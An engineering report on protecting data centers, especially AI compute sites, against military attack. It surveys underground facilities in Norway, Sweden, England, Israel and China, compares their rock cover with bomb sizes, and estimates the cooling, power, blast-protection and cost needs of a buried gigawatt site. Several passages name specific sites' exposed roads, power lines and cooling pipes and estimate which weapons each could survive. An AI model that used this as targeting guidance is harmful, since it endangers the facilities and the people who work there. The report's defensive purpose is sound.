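The Lefdal Mine Datacenter occupies a former olivine mine beside a fjord in western Norway. It lies 700 meters inside the mountain and 60 meters below sea level, according to DCD's *Data mining* (2025). Protection against a bomb depends on the thickness of the rock overhead, which neither figure measures. If the hillside rises at 15 degrees, a point 700 meters in has nearly 190 meters of rock above sea level, so the cover could easily exceed every figure in the earlier table for conventional bombs. An owner would want a survey to establish the actual thickness.

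Lefdal is the only site in this group built up for AI-sized loads. It supports liquid-cooled racks of 300 kilowatts, three times the power of the AI racks described earlier, and cools them with fjord water passed through heat exchangers. HPE (2025) delivered one of its computers, Olivia, which has 304 Nvidia AI chips and is Norway's most powerful supercomputer. DCD reported that Lefdal had 80 MW in use in December 2025, but RTTNews' *3i Infrastructure to invest about EUR 300 mln for majority stake* reported 37 MW operating three months later and another 43 MW under construction. The RTTNews figures add up to 80 MW, so DCD's figure probably includes capacity that customers had ordered but could not yet use.

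When Lefdal expanded its grid connection, it put the new transformers in separate halls deep inside the mountain. Mats Andersson, a Lefdal executive quoted in Datacenter Forum's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter expand power capacity with 60 MW*, said the main reason was to keep out people and drones. This is the clearest example of a commercial data center owner hardening power equipment against attack. The power lines outside are still exposed, and so is the road, which is the only way in and out according to Capacity's *Data Centre of the Month*.

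Green Mountain's data center at Rennesøy, near Stavanger, opened in 2013 inside a mountain where NATO stored ammunition until 1997, according to DLA Piper's *Military to Market* (2026). Designers of ammunition stores keep the chambers apart so that an accident in one does not set off the next, and the same spacing is useful for servers. The site has six halls, each containing a two-story concrete building that would also catch small falling rocks. Green Mountain's *SVG-Rennesøy* lists 25 MW of computing capacity but does not give the thickness of the rock.

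Seawater from a depth of 100 meters cools the halls. In October 2025 the county governor asked Green Mountain for the system's capacity, hourly discharge and temperature difference. The company's reply, *Svar på forvaltningsmelding* (2025), is on a government website. Such correspondence is a normal part of environmental regulation, but it also helps an attacker looking for the pipes.

### Other bunkers and tunnels

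A bunker in Kent, in southeast England, shows why depth alone is a poor guide to protection. The Royal Air Force built it in the early 1950s to control a radar network, and Cyberfort, a security company, now runs it as a data center. The Bunker's *Welcome To Dataland* describes 130,000 square feet (12,000 square meters) at a depth of 100 feet (30 meters), the same depth as Pionen. A grassy concrete mound marks the site, and the cover is probably mostly soil and concrete, not granite as at Pionen. Thirty meters of dry, compacted soil should be enough against a missile that explodes on contact but is borderline against a 2,000 lb general-purpose bomb. A 2,000 lb penetrator would require 45 to 57 meters.

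*Underground data fortresses* (Taylor, 2025), an anthropologist's account of a visit, describes the bunker as engineered to withstand megaton-class explosions. The claim is incomplete without a distance from the explosion, and it is hard to reconcile with the bunker's construction date, because the Soviet Union did not test a megaton-class bomb until 1955. Visitors see a 3-foot (0.9-meter) concrete cylinder that shows how thick the walls are. By the rule for charges lying on a slab, concrete that thick would barely keep a 90 kg drone warhead from blowing a hole through it, and fragments would still fly off the inside. The soil over the walls therefore provides much of the protection.

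Swiss Fort Knox consists of two bunkers under the Alps that the Swiss company Mount10 converted in 1996. It mainly stores backups, which need little power or cooling. Backups are the easiest service to run from a bunker because customers can wait a few days for them, which they could not do for a payment system.

Oracle's data center in Jerusalem is one of the few that a company built underground from the start. ServerNews' *«Ростелеком» намерен строить дата-центры под землёй для защиты от БПЛА* (2026) gives its depth as 50 meters. Press reports from its opening in 2021 say that Oracle expected it to keep running after a direct hit by a rocket, missile or car bomb, but Oracle did not specify the weapon's size. Fifty meters of sound rock would be enough against a 5,000 lb penetrator. However, if 50 meters is the depth of the lowest of several floors, the top floor may have only a small part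 of that rock above it.

Tencent, the Chinese internet company, also dug new tunnels for its data center, in a hill in Guizhou province. Chinese press reports describe more than 30,000 square meters of tunnels and plans for about 300,000 servers across the whole site. At 300 to 400 watts each, typical of ordinary servers, they would draw around 100 MW. It is unclear how much of that load would be inside the hill.

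### Cover compared with weapons

The last column gives the heaviest conventional weapon the rooms should survive, assuming the racks are spring-mounted and the weapon hits once, away from any shaft or entrance.

| Site | Original purpose | Depth and ground | Power | Source of depth and power | Heaviest weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pionen, Stockholm | Civil defense shelter, 1943 | 30 m, granite | 0.8 MW | Operator; Data Center Map | 2,000 lb penetrator |
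| Boyers, Pennsylvania | Limestone mine, 1902 | 61–67 m, limestone and the layers above it | 15.5 MW | Operator; US Department of Energy for 61 m | 30,000 lb penetrator, if the rock is sound |
| Lefdal, Norway | Olivine mine | Cover not published; 700 m into the mountain | 37 MW in March 2026 | Operator | Probably 30,000 lb penetrator |
| Rennesøy, Norway | NATO ammunition store | Not published | 25 MW | Operator only | Unknown |
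| Swiss Fort Knox | Bunkers | Not published; under the Alps | Not published | n/a | Unknown |
| Kent, England | Radar control bunker, early 1950s | 30 m, probably mostly soil and concrete | Not published | Operator only | Ballistic missile exploding on contact |
| Oracle, Jerusalem | Data center, 2021 | 50 m, ground not stated | Not published | ServerNews, citing Oracle's plans | 5,000 lb penetrator, if all 50 m is rock |
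| Tencent, Guizhou | Data center | Not published | Not published | n/a | Unknown |

Most of the figures probably came from the operators, even where another source repeats them. A directory such as Data Center Map has no obvious way to measure a bunker's power supply, and the Department of Energy was describing an energy-saving project rather than surveying the rock.

At every site with a known depth, the ground above should stop a one-way attack drone that lands on it. That much cover would have protected the servers from the drones that hit the data centers in the Gulf, but not the cooling equipment and power lines outside.

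### What the operators sell

Operators mostly advertise protection from ordinary hazards. Iron Mountain lists tornadoes, hurricanes, earthquakes, floods and electromagnetic pulses. Fierce Network's *Data centers are ugly. Why not bury them all?* quotes managers of two other American mine sites, who mention restricted entry and protection from natural disasters and potential physical attacks.

Many of these claims are sound. A tornado or a truck bomb in a parking lot can't do much to a room under 60 meters of rock, and thieves have few ways in. The air at Boyers stays at 12 to 13°C all year, which is good for paper and film as well as computers. Other claims need more evidence. A mine can flood from below, and Boyers contains a lake. Rock weakens an electromagnetic pulse, but power cables without filters can carry one inside. Cheyenne Mountain's designers added welded steel walls even under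 610 meters of granite.

Iron Mountain has certificates for information security, quality management, energy use and the handling of payment and health data. Green Mountain has a Tier III certificate, which means that staff can service any part of the power or cooling system without shutting down the servers. A surface building with thin metal walls can earn all of these certificates. None of the operators in the table appears to publish bomb test results, or a certificate showing which bomb its site can withstand and how many hits. None of the sites is publicly known to have taken a direct hit since it became a data center.

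Converting a bunker into a data center changes its structure, so a rating from its military days would not show what blast it can withstand now. Bahnhof blasted another 4,000 cubic meters of rock out of Pionen and altered its entrance. New holes for pipes and cables can weaken a wall or let blast pressure in. A customer concerned about bombs would need an independent engineer to assess the site in its current condition against a specific weapon.

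Operators have a commercial reason to leave such details vague. Taylor argues in a history of data bunkers for DCD that operators "play an active role in communicating the threats" that their buildings protect against. Karlung was unusually frank when he told Alger that human error causes most failures, so physical protection may not matter very much, but that customers like the solid feeling of the rock.

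Survival Condo, a Kansas company that models its bunkers on Cold War missile silos, has offered companies data centers 200 feet underground with concrete walls 9 feet thick. A physicist told Semafor that a missile landing within about 1,000 feet would still damage such a facility. Another expert said that keeping copies of data at several sites gives good protection "with a fraction of the cost." That advice suits a firm with a few terabytes of records better than the owner of an AI cluster.

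### Pionen to a gigawatt

Developers now plan large AI campuses of a gigawatt (1,000 MW) or more. Matching that would take 1,250 data centers the size of Pionen, 65 the size of Boyers or 40 the size of Rennesøy. Lefdal comes closest. It has assigned 80 MW to one level of the mine and 120 MW to another, and hopes to reach 400 MW by adding 200 MW on a third. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* projects that one surface site under construction in northern Norway will have 92 MW of computing power by the end of 2026, two and a half times what Lefdal was operating in March.

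Space is a smaller obstacle than these ratios suggest, because AI racks use so much power in so little room. Boyers has about half a kilowatt of capacity for each square meter of server space. At that density, a gigawatt would need 2 square kilometers, more than the entire underground campus. A standard hall at Lefdal has three floors of up to 800 square meters each and a capacity of 10 to 15 MW, around ten times as much per square meter as Boyers. A gigawatt would take 67 to 100 such halls. Andersson told Capacity that Lefdal's growth depends more on the supply of power than on room in the mountain.

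Most old mines and bunkers would have trouble reaching that density. Ceiling height is often the first difficulty. Lefdal's data halls are 12 meters high, which leaves room for three floors with pipes and cables between them. Bahnhof had to lower Pionen's floor by almost 2 meters to get enough airflow under the cabinets. During the blasting, instruments on the buildings above checked for damage. The work took about two and a half years, twice as long as Bahnhof had expected, and Karlung said he might not do it again.

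In mines like Boyers, pillars of rock that the miners left standing hold up the ceiling, commonly with rooms about 13 meters wide between them. An owner can't remove a pillar to fit a longer row of racks, because the ceiling would then have to span two rooms and the neighboring pillars would have to carry more weight. Racks, pipes and walkways have to fit the existing grid, while engineers can size a new tunnel to fit the equipment. Military bunkers are also hard to rearrange. The National Academies' *Panel 3* warns that customers may not realize that some walls must stay in place because they block electromagnetic pulses.

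Rock floors can hold almost any computer, but raised floors have lower weight limits. Pionen's raised floor is rated for about 2 metric tons per square meter. A fully loaded AI rack weighs roughly 1.4 metric tons and stands on about two-thirds of a square meter, so it slightly exceeds that limit unless a steel frame spreads the weight. Racks will probably get heavier. Andersson told DCD that Lefdal is planning wider doors and stronger floors for preassembled units it expects to receive within three to four years, each weighing 35,000 lb (16 metric tons) and measuring 3 by 6 by 3 meters.

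Such a unit also has to fit through the entrance to reach the hall. Baxtel's *Lefdal Underground Mine* gives the access road as 14 meters wide and 8.5 meters high, and Boyers has loading docks for full-size trucks. Pionen's entrance was too narrow even for a parking garage, which is partly why the cave was available. An owner who widens an entrance should also add a bend or a second barrier against missiles and blast.

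Controlling moisture is a constant expense. On a summer day at 28°C and 60 percent humidity, water condenses on anything cooler than about 19°C, and the rock at Boyers is well below that. Operators have to dry incoming air, or it will wet the walls and possibly the electronics. Groundwater was one of Karlung's main worries at Pionen. At Lefdal, 60 meters below sea level, a broken seawater pipe could let fjord water flow in under its own pressure, so the shutoff valves have to work even after a shock has cut the power.

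Cooling is the hardest limit to engineer around. Pionen's cabinets average 5.7 kilowatts, which cold air from the floor can handle. A 100-kilowatt rack would need about 8 cubic meters of air a second if the air warmed by 10°C, but only 2.4 liters of water a second for the same temperature rise. Liquid cooling therefore suits narrow tunnels, as long as the site has somewhere to send the heat, such as the deep fjord beside Lefdal. Most old bunkers have an air shaft sized for a few dozen people, so converting such a bunker into an AI data center would mean drilling large new openings through the rock that protects it.

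## Tunnels, cooling, power and cables that must reach the surface

A hall deep in a mountain can survive an attack undamaged and still stop working, because it depends on pipes, cables and tunnels that lead outside. The US Department of Defense's *Protective Construction Review Guide* (1961) gives the example of a missile base that is well protected except for its fuel supply lines.

A data center needs at least cooling, power and data links. If each has an independent 90 percent chance of surviving an attack, all three survive 73 percent of the time. Giving each one a second, fully separate route raises that to 97 percent, while adding rock above the servers does not change either figure.

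### A gigawatt of heat

Servers turn almost all of their electricity into heat, so a one-gigawatt site has to get rid of about a gigawatt of heat for as long as it runs. The water flow needed to carry it away is:

flow = P / (ρ × c × ΔT)

P is the heat in watts, ρ is the density of water (1,000 kg per cubic meter), c is the energy needed to warm 1 kg of water by 1°C (4,186 joules), and ΔT is how much the water warms. For a rise of 10°C, the flow is 24 cubic meters a second, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool in under two minutes. If the water moves at 2 meters per second, the site would need twelve pipes, each 1.1 meters across, to bring it in and twelve more to take it out.

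With air instead of water, the same temperature rise would take about 83,000 cubic meters a second.

Evaporation uses much less water, because each kilogram that evaporates absorbs about 2.4 megajoules. Removing a gigawatt of heat would evaporate roughly 36,000 cubic meters a day. The Department of the Army's *Designing Facilities to Resist Nuclear Weapon Effects* (1983) gives a planning figure of 55 cubic feet per megawatt-hour, which comes to about 37,000 cubic meters a day. Cooling towers also drain off some water to stop salts from building up, which might add another quarter.

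If the site sealed itself, it would have to store the heat instead.

| Way to absorb one day's heat from 1 GW | Amount needed |
|---|---|
| Melt ice and warm the water to 20°C | 230,000 m³ of ice |
| Warm water by 20°C | 1.0 million m³ |
| Warm rock by 20°C | 2.0 million m³ |

The water alone would fill more than four times the space excavated for the whole Cheyenne Mountain complex. The figure for rock is too optimistic because rock conducts heat slowly. In one day, most of the heat would travel only about half a meter into the rock, so the site would need around 5 square kilometers of tunnel wall or borehole surface to absorb it.

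A command post is much easier to cool. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Heating, Ventilating, and Air Conditioning of Hardened Installations* (2003), a reissue of a 1986 manual, gives the example of a post that produces about 0.6 megawatts of heat and has to stay sealed for ten days. If its cooling water starts at 11°C and can warm to 38°C, the post needs about 4,500 cubic meters, or slightly less if the surrounding rock absorbs some of the heat. Six AI racks produce as much heat as that post, and a gigawatt of heat would bring the same water to its limit in about eight minutes.

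WBDG, an online library of building standards, lists the manual as archived and replaced. The manual's advice on equipment is dated, but its heat calculations are still valid.

### Portals

A portal has to let in trucks, staff and new racks while keeping out blast and fragments. Designers therefore put a bend in the tunnel, as at Pickaxe Mountain, to stop fragments and weaken the blast wave. A dead-end pocket beyond the bend can catch debris that would otherwise pile up against the doors.

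The bend leads to a blast lock, a chamber with a blast door at each end. Staff open only one door at a time, so the site is never open to the outside. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers describes a layout in which a ventilated vestibule and an airtight door follow the lock to keep out contaminated air. A lock for trucks must be longer than the longest truck.

Large doors are difficult to build because the load on them grows with their area. The preassembled units that Lefdal expects would need an opening about 4 meters square. At a pressure of 690 kPa, the door and its frame would have to withstand a load of about 1,100 metric tons. Builders can make doors that strong, but an owner might prefer to use the large opening only during construction and then plug it, since individual racks fit through a much smaller door.

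A second portal on another side of the mountain gives staff a way out and repair crews a way in if rubble blocks the first. It also adds another opening to protect, but the risk of fire alone justifies it at a site where people work.

### Air shafts and blast valves

Even a water-cooled site needs fresh air for its staff and for its generators to burn fuel. *Structures to Resist the Effects of Accidental Explosions* (Dede, Linvin-Schramm and colleagues, 1985) describes fewer and smaller openings as the simplest and cheapest way to limit the pressure that leaks in. Designers fit blast valves to the remaining openings.

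In a poppet valve, a common type of blast valve, a spring holds a steel plate away from its seat and air flows around the plate. The blast wave pushes the plate against the seat in about 20 milliseconds, but some pressure gets past before the valve closes. At 690 kPa, the wave travels about 18 meters in that time. One remedy is a longer duct between the plate and the outlet, so that the valve closes before the wave reaches the end of the duct. Another is a plenum, an empty room behind the valve where the leaked pressure can spread out and weaken.

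Valves triggered by a distant sensor suit a site with a long tunnel, such as Cheyenne Mountain. Dede and colleagues judge such valves generally too slow for conventional explosions. They also describe self-closing louvers, which can let through as much as 40 percent of the pressure, and sand beds, which weaken short blasts where the airflow is small. Fragments can puncture a valve or jam it open, so the duct outside it should have a bend or a concrete shield.

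These devices work well for ventilation. *Breckenridge Blast-Actuated Closure Valve* (Breckenridge, 1966) describes a valve that a US Navy laboratory tested. It passes 0.33 cubic meters of air a second, which is useful for a shelter, but if that air warmed by 10°C it would remove only about 4 kilowatts of heat.

Blast valves cannot practically pass enough air to cool a gigawatt data center. The largest valves that Dede and colleagues list pass about 16.5 cubic meters a second, so the site would need around 5,000 for intake and another 5,000 for exhaust. If the pressure drop through the shafts and valves were 1.25 kPa, the fans would draw about 150 megawatts. At this scale, water has to carry the heat out through the rock.

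### Pipes, sea water and coolers

Blast can travel down an air shaft but not down a full water pipe, although pressure on the pipe's exposed end can send a surge through the water. Relief valves and surge tanks absorb the surge, and shutoff valves at the hall wall keep a broken pipe from draining the system or flooding the hall. A few meters of soil protect a pipe from fragments and most near misses. Separate routes matter more than burial, because a site that loses only two of twelve pipes can keep running if it slows its chips by about a sixth.

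Nearly all the cooling plant can go underground if a deep fjord, sea or large lake is nearby. Tunnels bring cold water to pumps and heat exchangers inside the rock and take it back warmer. The flow is large but familiar to civil engineers, because a one-gigawatt coastal nuclear reactor releases about two gigawatts of heat to the sea. Pumping 24 cubic meters a second up 30 meters would take about 9 megawatts. Only the intake and outfall have to be outside, and both can be deep underwater. They need screens against seaweed and debris, and environmental regulators may limit the temperature of the returned water.

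The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers considers rivers, ponds and shallow aquifers too vulnerable to rely on and wants enough stored coolant to last through an attack. A fjord is less vulnerable because no bomb could empty it, but the pumps and tunnels can still fail. A gigawatt site can't store enough coolant to last through a long repair, so it needs at least two intakes.

Inland sites usually have to release their heat to the air. A dry cooler blows outside air over coils of warm water and consumes no water. One large unit handles perhaps 1 to 2 megawatts, so the site would need 500 to 1,000 of them. The coolers have to stay outside, and they make much of a data center's noise. This limits one benefit of burial, which *There's A Big Problem With Building Data Centers Underground* (Fadilpasic, 2026) describes as appealing because data centers are loud and ugly.

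With 20-meter gaps between coolers, 670 units would cover about half a square kilometer, and losing ten would reduce cooling capacity by 1.5 percent. Each group needs its own shutoff valves, or one broken coil could drain the rest. Many liquid-cooled racks can use fairly warm water, so the coolers can work on hot days without refrigeration machines.

The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers describes hardened cooling towers, which are round, built of reinforced concrete and backed by a protected water tank. During an attack, the operators stop the fans, which a blast wave could spin too fast, and circulate water from the tank. Afterward they flush out the dust, restart the towers and then filter the circulating water. Replacing every cooler at a gigawatt site with hardened towers would take dozens of large ones. An owner would do better to harden only enough towers to cool the part of the load that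 can't stop.

### Transformers, power lines and generators

Most of the electrical equipment can go underground, even at a gigawatt site. Hydropower companies have built power stations of more than a gigawatt in rock caverns, often with the transformers inside. Transformer losses would add at most 10 megawatts to the heat the site has to remove. High-voltage cables in a tunnel can replace the last few kilometers of overhead line.

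Farther out, the power line stays exposed, but crews can often replace a damaged tower or span within days, while a large replacement transformer can take more than a year to arrive. An owner should therefore protect transformers first, as Ukraine did, and bring in lines from two separate substations.

Backup power is harder to bury. Diesel generators for the full load would burn about 6,000 cubic meters of fuel a day, or around 200 tanker trucks' worth. They would need about 1,300 cubic meters of air a second for combustion, which would take some 80 of the largest blast valves. They would also add heat. At 40 percent efficiency, they would need 2.5 gigawatts of fuel to make one gigawatt of electricity. The Department of the Army estimates that the exhaust can carry away about 20 percent of a site's waste heat, so the cooling system would have to remove 2 gigawatts instead of one.

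The Department of the Army reports tests in which pressure pulses of several hundred pounds per square inch hardly affected diesel engines, provided that the pulses reached the intake and exhaust together. It recommends engines without superchargers because superchargers are less sturdy. Nearly all large modern generators have turbochargers, so a buyer can't assume they are as tough as the engines tested. A practical arrangement would be to spread most generators around the surface and put perhaps 10 or 20 megawatts underground for pumps, controls and drainage.

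Once a site switches to backup power, its stored fuel starts to run down, so the Department of the Army asks when an unexplained loss of grid power should count as an attack. Data centers also lose grid power for ordinary reasons, and an operator that treats every outage as an attack will shut down far too often.

### Fiber and the full list of connections

Fiber-optic cables are the easiest connection to protect. They are thin, carry no heat and, if they contain no metal, don't conduct an electromagnetic pulse. Builders can bring them in on several sides through deep, narrow boreholes sealed against pressure and water. The owner has to check that the routes stay separate outside the site, because cables from different companies often meet at the same exchange.

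| Connection | Need at 1 GW | What can go underground | What stays outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea or deep-lake cooling | 24 m³ of water a second | Pumps, heat exchangers, tunnels | Underwater intakes and outfalls |
| Dry coolers | 83,000 m³ of air a second | Pipes and pumps | 500–1,000 coolers |
| Cooling towers | At least 36,000 m³ of water a day and about half as much air as dry coolers | Pipes, pumps, stored water | Towers |
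| Grid power | Two or more high-voltage lines | Transformers, switchgear, nearby cables | Rest of the lines |
| Diesel backup | 6,000 m³ of fuel a day | Fuel tanks, some generators | Most generators |
| Data | A few fiber cables | All cables near the site | Distant exchanges |
| Access | Trucks and staff | Tunnels and blast doors | Portals and roads |

Coastal sites can therefore bury much more of what they need than inland ones. If an inland site must run continuously at full power, its coolers limit its protection, however deep the halls are.

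### What can run sealed

The Department of the Army divides hardened sites by the blast pressure they must withstand. Sites built for tens of pounds per square inch can release heat to the air throughout an attack. Sites built for hundreds release only generator exhaust outside and send the rest of their heat to a reservoir. Sites built for thousands send everything to the reservoir. A gigawatt data center's cooling system might barely meet the lowest of these standards even if its halls meet the highest.

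It can still keep part of its load going. A reservoir of 100,000 cubic meters that warms by 20°C absorbs about 2,300 megawatt-hours.

| Load that keeps running | Time until the reservoir is too warm |
|---|---|
| 1,000 MW | 2.3 hours |
| 100 MW | 23 hours |
| 10 MW | 10 days |
| 1 MW | 3 months |

These times are for a site that still gets electricity from outside. If diesel generators inside the mountain supply it instead and are cooled by the same reservoir, their heat cuts the times roughly in half. The water also has to be cold when the attack comes. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers recommends keeping reservoirs full and cold at all times, because cooling one takes longer than most warnings allow. Cooling this one with 50 megawatts of spare chilling capacity would take about two days.

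Direct liquid cooling, which AI racks already use, makes a reservoir last longer because hot chips can still transfer heat to fairly warm water. If the water could warm by 30°C instead of 20°C, all the times in the table would be 50% longer.

Ten megawatts would run about 100 AI racks, or 1 percent of the site. That might keep a few urgent government services running, but it would not be enough to continue a large training run.

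### Powering down

The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers sorts hardened sites by what they have to do during an attack. Command centers keep working throughout, underground factories stop, are sealed and restart after repairs, and archives stay shut until the danger has passed. An AI data center resembles a factory more than a command center, because most of its value is in machines that can stop and restart.

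For most of the load, powering down to protect the chips is a more realistic aim than uninterrupted service. The cooling system only has to last long enough for a safe shutdown, which doesn't require a huge reservoir. If the cooling loop holds 10,000 cubic meters of water and the pumps keep running, a gigawatt of heat warms the water by 10°C in seven minutes. In that time the operator can slow the chips, save the state of a training run and switch off the racks. Batteries have to power the servers and pumps until the racks are off.

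The stored models are easy to preserve. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 2 terabytes and fits on one drive, which keeps its contents for months without power.

Shutting down at every warning would be expensive in a city with frequent air-raid alarms. A water-cooled site can keep running until sensors show that cooling or power is failing, because its pipes are already closed and the valves on its small air ducts shut by themselves.

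A powered-down site still needs a little electricity for drainage, fire detection and humidity control. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers notes that hardened sites need the most heating while on standby. Without the servers' heat, cold rock cools the air until water condenses on surfaces, possibly including circuit boards. Owners should also keep spare pumps and transformers under cover and fit pipe connections for temporary coolers.

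### Fire and smoke

Fire is more dangerous underground because smoke and people have few ways out. In September 2025, a lithium-ion battery fire at a South Korean government data center in Daejeon burned for about 22 hours and took down more than 600 public systems. Firefighters could reach that building from outside because it was above ground. In a tunnel, smoke and heat might keep them out much longer. Acidic smoke from burning plastic can also ruin electronics well beyond the flames.

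The Department of the Army recommends dividing floors into compartments of no more than 2,500 square feet (232 square meters), with walls that resist fire for two hours and dampers that close the air ducts. Lefdal's standard halls cover up to 800 square meters. At Lefdal's power density, a gigawatt would need 700 to 1,000 compartments of the recommended size. Many owners would find that impractical, but they could still put batteries, transformers and fuel in separate caverns.

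Fire suppression methods have drawbacks in a sealed space. Water fog cools well but leaves the air wet, so the Department of the Army wants dehumidifiers that can restore normal humidity within 24 hours. It also suggests putting fire-prone equipment in sealed enclosures filled with nitrogen or carbon dioxide. A leak of either gas can suffocate people, so staff need alarms and breathing equipment.

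Blast protection can make a fire worse because the valves that close to keep out blast pressure also trap smoke. The facility needs a protected exhaust fan and someone with the authority to open the valves while an attack may still be going on.

A shortage of fresh air develops more slowly. Twenty people in halls with 50,000 cubic meters of air would take more than a month to raise the carbon dioxide level to 1 percent, the limit that the Department of the Army sets for air leaving a room. Smoke, engine exhaust or leaking refrigerant could make the air dangerous within minutes.

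### Flooding

If one of the twelve supply pipes described earlier broke, it would lose 120 cubic meters of water in the minute before its valve closed, enough to cover an 800-square-meter floor to a depth of 15 cm. In a site cooled by sea water, the heat exchangers should sit in a separate, lower chamber so that sea water never enters the data halls.

Groundwater constantly seeps into the caverns, and ground shock can open new cracks that let more in. The Department of the Army recommends draining the soil above the site, drilling drain holes around the caverns and injecting cement grout into wet rock. Builders should measure the flow through every season before deciding how much drainage the site needs.

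Pumps may lose power in an attack, so the manual calls for water to drain by gravity into an underground reservoir large enough to hold everything that seeps in while the site is sealed. Seepage of 10 liters a second would fill 26,000 cubic meters in 30 days. An owner who can choose the mountain could avoid most of the digging for the reservoir by placing the halls above the valley floor, so water can run out through a sloping drain.

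## What it costs to bury a gigawatt of computing

The United Arab Emirates is rethinking a 5-gigawatt AI campus because Iran struck data centers in the Gulf, according to six people familiar with the plans who spoke to Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). The campus was designed as a single site of 10 square miles (26 square kilometers) in Abu Dhabi, but it will now probably become a network of data centers across the country, some of them underground. Officials are also considering putting the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. Most of the UAE is flat desert, so those sites would have to be in the north and northeast, in Ras Al Khaimah or Fujairah.

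G42, the Abu Dhabi company that leads the project, replied that work was progressing as planned and that it was continually reviewing the details. Both accounts can be true, because the first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, is already under construction at a reported cost of $30 billion, and two people told Reuters that it would go ahead with some changes to protect it from air attack. In September its developer, Khazna, still expected to deliver the first 200 megawatts by the end of the year, according to Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues in *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) gave the same target in late October. Burial would therefore mostly affect the other four gigawatts. Reuters could not find out how close officials were to a final plan, or how much the changes would add to the cost and schedule.

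Russia's largest internet provider, Rostelecom, also plans to build underground and is in talks with the mining company Nornickel about a joint data center, according to Meduza's *Russian telecom giant Rostelecom to build underground data centers* (2026). Nornickel would contribute its experience in digging and mine safety, and ServerNews adds that it has mines in regions with a suitable climate. Rostelecom treats burial as the third level of protection, after keeping copies of the data at a backup site and spreading computing over several distant sites. Kommersant reports that Rostelecom chooses the combination of levels to suit each customer's needs and budget. These accounts give no depth, capacity or price for the planned site.

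### Published estimates

Larry Hall, who owns the Kansas bunker company Survival Condo, says a new underground data center hardened against nuclear weapons costs more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States, twice as much as a new surface building (Jones, 2026, *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*). A data center of average size would cost about $200 million before power, cooling and servers. Existing bunkers are cheaper. Hall's firm priced a 54,000-square-foot bunker at $45 million, or about $830 per square foot. Most of his clients want small sites, so his price may not hold for a gigawatt data center.

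Denis Patrikeev of the Russian firm iKS-Consulting estimates that an underground data center costs 30 to 40 percent more than a surface one of the same capacity and reliability. The extra money goes on mining, waterproofing and underground ventilation, according to ServerNews. Analyst Eldar Murtazin says in Lenta.ru's *Строительство дата-центров в отработанных угольных карьерах назвали слишком дорогим* (2026) that data centers in caves or under water would cost several times as much as ordinary ones. Maxim Lagutin, a data protection consultant, thinks underground data centers are feasible but probably uneconomic, according to Agency Moskva's *Подземные ЦОД могут оказаться экономически нецелесообразными* (2026).

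Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates apply to different parts of the budget. Chips and other computing equipment make up 70 to 80 percent of an AI data center's capital cost, according to the Carnegie Endowment study *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). If the same share holds for Stargate UAE, its buildings, power and cooling account for $6 billion to $9 billion of the $30 billion. Patrikeev's 30 to 40 percent would then add $1.8 billion to $3.6 billion. Applied to the chips as well, it would add $9 billion to $12 billion, but all of his reasons concern construction, so the smaller range is more plausible. The "several times" estimate can only apply to an empty building, because tripling the whole budget would mean spending another $60 billion on excavation and concrete.

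Burial also seems to add a larger percentage to the cost of an ordinary data center than to that of an AI one. Rostelecom is planning a 100-megawatt data center for 100 billion rubles, according to www1.ru's *Rostelecom is building a 100 MW data center for 100 billion rubles* (2026). That is about $12 million per megawatt at November's exchange rate, compared with $30 million for Stargate UAE, so the same cavern would raise Rostelecom's bill by more than twice the percentage.

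### An estimate from built caverns

Another way to estimate the cost is to calculate how much rock a gigawatt of computing would displace. Crusoe, the developer of the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, announced eight buildings with about 4 million square feet (370,000 square meters) of floor area for 1.2 gigawatts, or roughly 310,000 square meters per gigawatt. If each floor needs 6 meters of height for racks, pipes and cables, the volume is 1.9 million cubic meters. Pump rooms and workshops bring it to about 2 million.

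This figure is conservative, because a gigawatt at the power density of Lefdal's halls in Norway would need at most half as much space.

The Jurong Rock Caverns, which store oil deep under Singapore's Jurong Island, are about the right size to compare with a buried data center. A typical cavern there is 20 meters wide, 27 meters high and 300 meters long, according to *Rock engineering practice for development*. That is tall enough for four floors of servers, so a gigawatt of computing would fill about 13 of them.

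The Jurong oil caverns cost S$950 million, according to Chia (2014), in *Singapore digs deep to realise oil storage dream*, and JTC's *A sight to behold* gives their storage volume as 1.47 million cubic meters. At the exchange rate of the time and adjusted for inflation, that is about US$720 per cubic meter of usable space. The price includes excavation beyond the caverns themselves. Amberg Engineering's *Jurong Rock Cavern* puts the total excavation at about 3 million cubic meters, and Lim (2014) reports 3.5 million, so builders removed at least two cubic meters of rock for each cubic meter of storage. The final cost may have been higher, because three of the caverns were unfinished when officials gave the S$950 million figure.

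In 2019 Abu Dhabi's national oil company awarded a $1.21 billion contract for caverns in Fujairah, UAE, to hold 42 million barrels of oil, or 6.7 million cubic meters. In 2026 prices that is about $240 per cubic meter, a third of Jurong's cost. Better rock and larger scale probably explain much of the gap, although the final cost often exceeds the contract price.

Two million cubic meters would cost about $0.5 billion at the Fujairah price and $1.4 billion at the Jurong price. Servers, unlike oil, can't sit against damp, nearly bare rock, so the remaining rows in the table are rough allowances for what a data center needs beyond an oil store.

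| Item | Lower case | Higher case |
|---|---|---|
| Caverns and access tunnels | $0.5 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Waterproof lining and extra rock bolts | $0.3 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Portals, blast doors, air shafts and valves | $0.2 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Cooling pipes, pumps and their tunnels | $0.3 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Underground transformers and cables | $0.2 billion | $0.5 billion |
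| Shock mounts, fire walls and drainage | $0.3 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Allowance for overruns | $0.6 billion | $1.0 billion |
| **Total** | **$2.4 billion** | **$5.3 billion** |

The lining figure is based on an assumed 300,000 square meters of wall and roof at $1,000 to $2,000 per square meter. The cooling figure starts from the 24 large pipes that a gigawatt requires, each about 2 kilometers long. Shock mounts for 10,000 racks, at $20,000 per rack, would account for $0.2 billion of their row. Any of these guesses could be off by half without changing the total much.

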